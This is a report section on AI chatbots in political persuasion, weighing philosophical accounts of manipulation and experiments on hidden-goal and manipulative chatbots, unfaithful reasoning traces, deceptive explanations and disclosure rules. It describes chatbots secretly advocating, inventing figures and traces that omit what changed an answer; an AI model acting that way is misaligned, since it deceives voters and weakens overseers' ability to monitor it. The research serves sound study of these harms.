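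Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's original account uses the manipulator's, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes it as centred on the influencer. On this account, a campaign worker who sincerely believes the 30% figure isn't manipulating anyone by repeating it. Other philosophers think the belief only has to be false, even if the speaker thinks it's true.

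### Where the accounts agree and where they split

The table applies each account to the four chatbots. The fabricator has two rows because it matters whether the campaign knew the figure was invented.

| Chatbot | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No |
| Open advocate | No | No | No |
| Hidden advocate | Yes | Probably not | If the voter takes it to be neutral |
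| Fabricator, campaign knows | Yes | Yes, on a loose reading | Yes |
| Fabricator, campaign doesn't know | No | Unclear | Only if the speaker's own view doesn't matter |

None of the accounts condemns the open advocate for taking a side, though a stricter test might. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. A language model told to take a side doesn't accept its reasons in any ordinary sense. But a barrister may not accept theirs either, so this test would exclude a lot of advocacy that most people consider legitimate.

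The accounts disagree about whether the hidden advocate manipulates voters. The advocate gives voters relevant facts to think about, so it's hard to say that it bypasses reason, although Sunstein could argue that nobody deliberates properly without knowing who is talking. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on what the voter believes. A voter who thinks the "helper" is impartial has a false belief that the campaign wanted them to have, but one who suspects a campaign is behind it and already knows what the bonds will cost may have no false beliefs.

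Google DeepMind researchers have defined rational persuasion in two ways that could classify the hidden advocate differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the hidden advocate arguably does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) says that rational persuasion also relies on transparent goals, and the hidden advocate fails that requirement. Susser co-wrote the earlier paper, but its formal definition of manipulation doesn't mention hiding and requires instead that an AI exploit biases or misrepresent information in a way that is likely to damage someone's decision-making.

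The hidden-influence account gives the best answer for voters. They can't check most of what a chatbot tells them, so knowing its aim is one of the few ways they can decide how much to trust it. A chatbot that hides its advocacy withholds that information, which it could disclose in one sentence.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Suppose the Yes campaign only told its chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, and the model invented the 30% figure itself. Nobody at the campaign meant to deceive anyone, and it's doubtful that a language model has the kind of intentions these accounts require. But it would be odd if the campaign could avoid the charge of manipulation by not checking what its chatbot said.

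Some philosophers have suggested dropping the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or saying that machines manipulate only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk's proposal seems more useful. He thinks manipulators are careless because they influence people without regard for whether their method shows those people any real reason to agree. The philosopher Claudia Mills makes a similar point about how manipulators treat reasons, writing that "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one".

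This fits the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to choose among a chatbot's drafts, because its scores did not depend on whether an argument was sound. A campaign that used this method without checking the results would be careless in Klenk's sense, even if every sentence turned out to be true.

That may be too strict, since human campaigns also test slogans and keep whatever works. But someone usually reads a slogan before it goes out. A campaign could similarly check a sample of its chatbot's conversations and remove claims it can't support.

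### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can be wrong even if it does the person good. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves, from outcome harm. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it works and leads the person to believe or do something against their own interests.

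Persuasion can harm people through its method or its outcome, and either harm can occur without the other. A man might manipulate a friend into not going back to an abusive partner. She is better off, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which someone offers good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and the listener agrees, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child gets ill even though the argument was respectful.

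In politics, harm to the voter is a poor test of manipulation. To show that a chatbot harmed a voter by getting them to vote yes on a water bond, you would have to show that a yes vote was against the voter's interests, which is much of what the two campaigns dispute. An election authority that judged chatbots by their outcomes would therefore have to take a side on the bond. It could stay neutral and still check whether a chatbot had hidden its sponsor or made up a figure.

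### True facts, faster than anyone can check them

One could also argue that even true facts undermine people's reasoning if they arrive faster than anyone can check them. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation when nothing limited it. At a minute per claim, a voter would need more than half an hour to check them all.

Speed and volume alone can't make an explanation manipulative, or too many harmless things would count. California's official voter guide, for example, is harmless even though nobody checks every figure in it. Readers can also take their time with text on a screen, however quickly the AI produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made clear that they don't want to hear them, which is too much influence but doesn't seem to be manipulation.

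Whether giving readers many facts is manipulation depends on how the number of facts changes their minds. If each fact adds something to the case for the bonds, the reader has good reason to become more confident. A reader who is simply impressed by how many there are may end up more confident than the facts justify, and on Noggle's account, a campaign that aimed for this would be manipulating people. A campaign might also try to wear people down. Michael Cholbi has argued that people whose resistance is exhausted may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. We can't tell from the experiments so far which of these happens.

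The objection is much stronger when some of the facts are false, as they often were for the most persuasive chatbots, because the reader can't tell which ones to reject. If all the facts are true and relevant, the reader isn't wrong to believe them, and the problem is more likely to be what the chatbot left out.

### Is leaving out the other side only what campaigns have always done?

A leaflet for the water bonds probably wouldn't mention the interest either, so a defender of the hidden advocate could say that it does nothing new. Besides, every explanation leaves something out. Even the balanced chatbot could give the cost as $3.5 billion or, if the state has 10 million households, as about $12 per household per year. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the measure sound much cheaper.

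Some selections can be unacceptable even if every explanation has to select. "Nudges", which steer people by the way they present a choice, have been defended on similar grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Long use doesn't make a tactic honest either. Political methods that we would now call manipulative were already in use when Machiavelli recommended them.

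An AI system that advocates openly is comparable to a campaign leaflet, because voters who know that a message comes from a campaign expect it to leave things out and can look for the other side's answer. When the advocacy is hidden, voters have no reason to look for that answer.

Even a chatbot that openly takes a side is harder to answer than a leaflet, because its conversations are private. The No campaign can read a leaflet and reply to it, but may never learn what a chatbot told each voter. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that persuasion by AI is a new kind of risk partly because it lacks human review. They also point out that a chatbot can adjust to each reply and work gradually over a long conversation.

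On the other hand, a voter can ask a chatbot about what it left out, which nobody can do with a leaflet. If the voter asks what the bonds would cost with interest, the open advocate can answer, or it can say that it only presents the Yes campaign's case. If it says that the $2 billion is the full cost, it is deceiving the voter. This suggests that one-sided chatbots should be allowed to leave out the other side's case until someone asks for it, but not to give a misleading answer when asked. Testers could check this by asking each campaign's chatbot for the strongest argument against its own position.

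### What Google DeepMind measured

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They used Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. In the policy experiments, each participant considered one of three proposals from their own country, such as a single national minimum wage in India or work requirements for some people on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes.

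Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

| Group | What participants did | What the chatbot's instructions were |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | Read six cards arguing for one side | No chatbot |
| Hidden goal | Chatted for at least five exchanges | Argue for one side, but don't invent information or deceive |
| Told to manipulate | Chatted for at least five exchanges | Argue for one side using specific manipulative tactics |

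Afterwards, participants rated their view again. They could also sign a petition and give up part of a small bonus (£3 in Britain) to support a civic group that shared their final view. The groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

On policy, people who talked to either chatbot were more likely than those given the cards to strengthen a view that matched the chatbot's side, to cross the midpoint of the scale if they had started on the other side, and to sign the petition. The differences in donations weren't statistically significant. The two chatbots didn't differ significantly from each other on any of these measures.

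The chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative cues more often than the one with only a hidden goal, but it was not detectably more persuasive. Another AI model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight such cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on another group of people. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other.

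These percentages depend on the AI that did the checking. On a set of clear examples, it was right 94.8% of the time, 92.8% of the replies it flagged really contained the cue, and it caught 93.8% of the real cues. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the clean examples. If it made the same mistakes in the experiment, the true share x of the hidden-goal chatbot's replies that contained a cue would satisfy

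0.938x + 0.046(1 − x) = 0.088,

which gives about 4.7%. Nearly half of the flagged replies would then be false alarms. The same correction lowers 30.3% only to about 29%, so the gap between the chatbots would be even wider. The checker did much worse on a harder set made up largely of borderline cases, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the large gap between the chatbots is probably real.

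People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked some group or made them doubt their surroundings. The appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off. Or the chatbot may have turned to them after its other arguments had failed, in which case they would be a result of people's resistance and not its cause. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of these could be due to chance.

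Manipulative instructions made more difference on other subjects. They made the chatbot better at strengthening people's preferences between two investment funds and at getting people to switch between two food supplements. The results also varied by country. On policy, Indian participants were more likely than the others to sign or donate, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A developer that tested its model only on American politics could easily miss a problem with other subjects or in other countries.

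A developer can count cues to measure how often its model uses known tactics, but the count can't reveal whether a chatbot is secretly arguing for one side. The chatbot with a hidden goal had much the same job as the "water measure helper", and the checker flagged fewer than one in ten of its replies. On the hidden-influence account, the researchers were manipulating people in all three groups. Even the cards gave only one side, though they were presented as summaries of opinions from the top Google search results.

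The experiment therefore can't show how much hiding the chatbots' goal added to their influence. Measuring that would take a fourth group, whose chatbot said at the start which side it would argue for. People in the American election experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them and their views still shifted, so a chatbot can have some effect without hiding its aim.

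## Does seeing an AI's reasoning help people judge its advice?

People are generally more willing to accept an AI's answer when they see reasons for it, but there is only weak evidence that they get better at spotting wrong answers. Seeing arguments for and against the answer seems to help more than seeing only arguments for it. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, trivia and moral dilemmas, where researchers can decide in advance what counts as a mistake, which is much harder to do with policy advice.

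### Three kinds of text that pass for reasoning

Suppose a chatbot recommends voting for a $2 billion water bond, and the voter clicks "show reasoning". The text that appears could be one of three things.

The reasoning people see could be the reasoning trace, the step-by-step and often long and untidy text that many current models produce before their answer. In a trace, a model might miscalculate the interest on the bonds and then correct the mistake.

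The reasoning that users see may be a summary of the model's full reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries, while the Chinese company DeepSeek shows its R1 model's full trace.

The explanation could instead be a justification that a model writes after the answer exists, and a different model may have chosen that answer. The justification only has to support a given conclusion, so it can be convincing without describing how the answer was chosen.

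Readers can't tell whether the reasons in an ordinary chatbot reply, such as those Claude gave Mia Taylor for backing Karen Bass, are a justification or a tidied-up version of a trace.

### How often does a trace leave out what changed the answer?

Of the three, the trace is the most likely to be faithful, because everything a model writes affects what it writes next. But something can influence an answer without appearing in the trace. Researchers test for this by introducing an influence and checking whether it appears in the trace.

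Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions from academic tests. Each model answered once without help and again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and used another AI to judge whether the trace acknowledged this. The faithfulness rate is then

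traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option.

Traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switched answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge it more often. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was an expert's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

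Social hints like these are the most likely to come up in a conversation about politics. A voter might mention that her brother, an economist, supports the water bond. If that makes the model more likely to recommend a yes vote, it may still discuss only pipes and interest rates in its reasoning.

The lowest rates are probably somewhat too low, because a model can also switch answers by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge. In another condition, Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and the models switched to it 186 times. Suppose chance alone produced that many switches with every hint, and none of those traces acknowledged the hint. The corrected rate for the hint about an earlier answer, which produced 650 switches, would be

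(0.355 × 650) ÷ (650 − 186) = 50%.

The same correction raises the rate for an expert's opinion from 53.9% to about 59%, so many traces leave out what changed the answer even under this generous assumption.

The method of judging matters even more. When Young used a keyword search and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges, the rate for expert opinions was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Many of these traces probably mentioned the professor without saying that his opinion decided the answer. Young also reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A single percentage for how honest AI reasoning is therefore means little. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that reasoning models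 are more faithful than other models but far from perfect, which fits all these numbers.

By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would often miss it. For an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but answers to multiple-choice questions are short and may leave no room for it.

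This could matter for a chatbot that a campaign secretly runs. The instruction to argue for yes might well appear in its trace, even if it never appears in its replies. A campaign that hides its name can hide the trace too, so voters are unlikely to benefit, but an election authority with access to the traces could learn a lot from them. Even incomplete traces can be useful for this. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young describes, make a similar argument about using traces to monitor AI systems.

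### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Even a perfectly faithful trace is useful to voters only if it helps them judge the answer. Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people do this, with 125 high school graduates and difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

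The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Each group saw the answer either alone or with one kind of explanation. The researchers defined false trust as the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
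| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which doesn't support their conclusion that traces and justifications increase it. The trace was an improvement, because it led people to accept more right answers and about as many wrong ones. The evidence against the justification is stronger, since people who saw it accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

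But these differences could easily be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly

1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

The true margin of error is probably wider, because each person made several of the judgments. The study's most encouraging result is a difference of only about 7 points between arguments on both sides and no explanation.

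Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the justifications but only 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model had written the justifications, after being given the answer and told to explain why it was correct. It had no access to how DeepSeek-R1 had reached the answer, so the justifications couldn't have described that process.

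People accepted 87% of answers when they found the AI's reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged whether answers were correct more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (67% compared with 56%). They rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

It also matters that the AI in this study was wrong half the time. If a is the share of its answers that are right, c the share of right answers that people accept and w the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

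false trust = (1 − a)w ÷ [(1 − a)w + ac].

If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, false trust would be 4.5% with no explanation, 3.7% with a trace and 3.5% with arguments on both sides. People would judge more answers correctly with the trace (74%) than with arguments on both sides (67%), because arguments against the answer lead them to reject some correct answers. Showing both sides is therefore most useful when a chatbot is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is wrong.

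### Readers who already agree

Unlike exam candidates, voters usually bring opinions to a conversation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgments, on which people also tend to have a view already. They showed 800 people one case each, with an image, a description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning, which was either sound or contained one planted flaw. Participants said whether they saw an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

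| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some of the people who reported an error were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported one in sound reasoning. If 15.5% of those who missed a real flaw also reported an error, then only about 28% of people noticed a missing step ((39.4 − 15.5) ÷ (100 − 15.5)), compared with 63% who noticed a contradiction.

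Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) and less strongly with spotting an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues infer that people judge the AI mainly by whether they like its conclusion. That is plausible, but the comparison favours agreement a little, because people rated trust and agreement one after the other on the same seven-point scale, while error detection was a yes-or-no question. Flaws did reduce trust when people noticed them. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, trust was 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who didn't, which is almost as high as for sound reasoning. The researchers note that these results don't show that agreeing with an AI makes people less attentive. Disliking a verdict may lead people to look harder for mistakes, or finding a mistake may turn them against the verdict.

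People were less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident. When it used words such as "clearly" and "definitely", 40.5% reported one, compared with 47.0% for a neutral tone and 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". These percentages seem to include people who saw sound reasoning, because the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone was 58%. So confident wording may also have discouraged people from reporting errors that weren't there. Tone barely changed agreement or trust.

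People noticed missing steps less than any other flaw, but missing steps were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six AI models. Some of those steps may have been too obvious to need stating, but the interest on a water bond is not obvious enough to leave out.

### Explanations that defend a falsehood

Besides containing planted mistakes in reasoning, an explanation can be written to make people believe something false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 Americans rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, an AI told them whether the statement was true, and they could revise their answer. The AI was deceptive about half the time. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others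 also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. Details like these make a false claim sound as if someone has checked it.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking didn't reliably protect people. Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were illogical, meaning that their reasons wouldn't have supported the verdict even if true.

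One of the preprint's examples shows that a confident label can mislead. It labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. One wrong trivia item wouldn't account for the results on headlines, which other participants rated.

Later evidence suggests that deception has less of an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. They conclude that people are about as susceptible to an AI that misleads as to one that informs. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so developers could do more than readers to prevent this. In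 *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones.

### What helps people catch errors?

In the exam study, participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. The researchers told a model to write up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 words against it, whether or not there was much to say. The arguments against one correct solution to a calculus problem mostly listed mistakes that somebody could have made. In politics, the same method could make a weak objection look as serious as a strong one. To prevent this, a chatbot would have to say how good each argument is, and people would again have to decide whether to trust its judgment.

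The layout of the reasoning may matter as well. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. Plain step-by-step text worked best. People found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct examples. The most popular format presented a plan and then carried it out, but people found only 57.1% of the faulty steps in it and raised false alarms 19.2% of the time. Each person checked only one example in each format, so these rates are imprecise. The 7.7% is probably two false alarms, and the 19.2% is probably five. The study still gives a reason not to choose a format by asking people which one they like.

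Links to sources are promising because they let people check a claim against something other than the chatbot. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues that used general-knowledge questions. In it, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But people may not act on what they learn from sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that links each claim in an AI's answer about academic research to its evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Some participants were short of time, as many voters are.

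Stating uncertainty can also help people judge an AI's advice. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, describe earlier studies in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people more likely to check an answer and less likely to rely on a wrong one. In their own experiment with 304 people, however, detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most, and highly confident ones were less likely to make people switch sides. A campaign could therefore make its chatbot more convincing by having it express a little doubt. Stating uncertainty only helps voters if the chatbot expresses more of it when it is more likely to be wrong.

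Finding out afterwards whether the AI was right may help people most. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI. One version always argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Even though the questions had definite answers, several minutes of conversation weren't enough for people to work out that the unreliable AI was always wrong.

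### From exam questions to policy

None of these experiments had voters judge an AI's advice on how to vote, and some are more relevant to that situation than others.

| Study | What people judged | Closest equivalent in policy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Exam answers in maths and science | Checking a figure, such as the cost of a loan |
| Lim and colleagues | Arithmetic, factual and logic problems | Finding the faulty step in a calculation |
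| Jones and colleagues | Science, logic and probability questions | Learning whether a chatbot is reliable |
| Danry and colleagues | News headlines and trivia | Believing a claim about what someone said or did |
| Park and colleagues | Moral verdicts | Reading reasons for a view you already hold |
| Wu and colleagues | Factual claims and opinions | Changing your opinion after reading a comment |

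Advice on a policy usually mixes several kinds of claim. The claim that the water bond would cost about $3.5 billion with interest is arithmetic, so the results on exam questions should carry over to it reasonably well. The claim that repairs would lower water bills is a forecast, which nobody can check before the vote. Whether the state should spend the money on pipes or schools depends on what the voter cares about, so a voter can find no fault in the reasoning and still reasonably vote no. False trust isn't defined for this last kind of claim, because there is no answer key to show which recommendations were wrong.

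Some of the problems are probably worse in politics. Voters rarely get the feedback that protected people in the study by Jones and colleagues, since they can't learn from an election result whether they chose well, and a policy's effects can take years to appear. Voters also have stronger loyalties than people reading about an unfamiliar moral dilemma, so they may be even less likely to examine reasons for a conclusion they like. But they can look things up, ask the chatbot what it left out and hear from the other campaign. Most of these participants could do none of these things.

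Arguments on both sides are the most useful format to try on policy questions because they supply missing information, which readers are worst at noticing. They can also be used when a question has no right answer. The statistical evidence for them is limited, but a voter loses little by asking for them.

Researchers could test this without deciding how anyone should vote. They could put one false figure into an explanation of a ballot measure, leave out one major cost, and show it to voters as a reasoning trace, a summary, a justification or arguments on both sides. They would then count how many voters noticed each problem and how many could state the best case for the side they rejected.

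## Does disclosure weaken an AI's influence, and what does the law require?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI makes little or no difference to how much it persuades them. In a British experiment, telling them what the AI was trying to make them believe cut its effect roughly in half. Most of the rules that now apply to campaign chatbots in Europe and the United States require only that people be told they are talking to an AI.

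### Three versions of one conversation

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy positions (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They took the positions and the chatbot's instructions from the large British persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The instructions told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model, and each conversation lasted two to six rounds.

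The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another got an identity disclosure, which told them they were talking to an AI. A card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge stayed on screen for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner repeated the message throughout.

The remaining group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and warned that these included an order not to admit it was trying to persuade. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it couldn't adapt.

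| Outcome | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's position (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Felt the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Argued back in their heads (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Found the campaign's approach acceptable (1–7) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
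| Wanted to penalize the campaign (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The figures on the seven-point scales are estimates for someone who started out neutral on the policy.

After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the estimated effect of the AI label on persuasion was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The label therefore probably did not reduce the chatbot's influence by more than about two points. Adding the intent disclosure reduced that influence by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

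The claim that disclosure halved the effect is less certain than the 6.8-point difference. The experiment had no active control, so some of the movement in each group might have happened anyway. If two points of it would have, the share of the effect that survived disclosure would be

(6.3 − 2) ÷ (12.6 − 2) = 41%.

People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may also be reluctant to admit that it succeeded, so some of the reduction could be in what they reported rather than what they believed.

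### Why an AI label changes so little

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group without a label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. Among participants who were shown a label, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so few overlooked it.

This experiment therefore can't show what a label does when people would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a persuasive message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected only factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model,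 told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. People told that an AI wrote the message moved about one point less than people told that a human expert wrote it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). The difference between the AI label and no label was about 0.1 points. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

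About nine in ten people who saw a label believed it. When the researchers excluded those who didn't, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.8 points but was still not statistically significant (95% interval from 3.7 points less to 0.1 more), and the gap between the AI label and no label stayed close to zero. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. The AI label therefore changed what many people believed about the author but had little or no effect on how much the message persuaded them.

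Older participants were a possible exception, moving about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. Gallegos and colleagues found no similar effect for several other characteristics, including party and education, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The label's wording may also have helped the AI, because "expert AI model" is a more flattering description than any law requires.

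The same seems to hold for conversations. Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied dialogues in which a language model argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the dialogues worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

A likely reason is that all these systems persuaded people with facts and arguments. A claim about hospital waiting times is about equally relevant whoever makes it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might matter more if an AI wrote in a personal, human-sounding style, since a story about a sick parent is much less moving when readers know an AI wrote it.

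KERA News reports that AI companies are training bots to sound like political candidates in text messages. None of the experiments discussed here tested a chatbot that posed as a particular politician. A voter who thinks her congressman is typing his own replies is wrong about who is paying attention to her, and a label would correct that belief even if it had no effect on her vote.

### Why stating the aim does more

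Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to this model, people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and they use that knowledge to defend themselves once they recognize an attempt. A shopper who hears that a jacket suits him will take the compliment differently if he knows the speaker earns a commission. A disclosure helps only if the listener learns something new from it about the speaker's purpose.

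The other measures fit this account. People who saw the intent disclosure were more aware of being persuaded, argued back more in their heads, and were about twice as likely to disagree openly in the chat. They also rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale. They weren't significantly angrier, which suggests they were examining the arguments and not just reacting against being pushed.

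This doesn't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift. The researchers asked about it after participants had given their final opinion, so those who hadn't changed their minds may have explained this to themselves by saying they had looked for flaws. The chats are better evidence because participants wrote their messages before giving that opinion. But the researchers measured disagreement by searching for a short list of phrases, such as "not convinced", and most participants never used any of them.

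It is also unclear which part of the disclosure worked. The card revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instructions to hide the goal together. Those instructions are damning, and an honest campaign would have none to disclose. If people mainly reacted to the secrecy, a law requiring campaigns to disclose a chatbot's goal would do less than the experiment suggests, because campaigns would remove the instructions to hide it. A follow-up experiment could test this by telling one group only that the chatbot is meant to persuade them to support the policy, and telling another that it was also instructed to hide this.

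Naming a sponsor may not be enough either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation to all three groups as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". If people noticed this before the chat, those without the intent disclosure moved about 13 points even though they knew a campaign was behind it. But the clearest mention of the campaign came in questions after the conversation, so people may have noticed it too late for it to matter.

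The researchers acknowledge other limits. They chose 60 positions on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the earlier study, with effects of 10 to 21 points. The disclosure helped about as much on the less persuasive half as on the more persuasive half, but all 60 came from the upper part of the original list. They also tested only one model with one set of instructions, in a country where the EU's rules don't apply.

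Habituation is probably the most serious limit on applying this finding to policy. These participants saw one unusual card and had to wait ten seconds before they could dismiss it. A voter who sees the same warning for the fiftieth time may pay it no more attention than a cookie notice. But participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could leave. In real life, some people would close the chat as soon as they read what it was for, so disclosure would protect people more than the experiment could measure.

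### Is the influence that remains legitimate?

Part of the remaining effect comes from people who didn't absorb the disclosure. Only 79.1% of those who saw it could recall it afterwards, along with 1.4% of the label-only group, who hadn't seen it. If the disclosure affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them was

6.66 ÷ 0.777 = 8.6 points,

where 6.66 is the difference between the two groups in this analysis and 0.777 is the difference in recall. Even these people would still have moved between four and five points. The assumption is generous, though, since someone can act on a warning and forget it ten minutes later.

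The rest probably comes from the facts themselves. Learning that someone wants to persuade you is a reason to check their claims and wonder what they have left out, but not to ignore everything they say.

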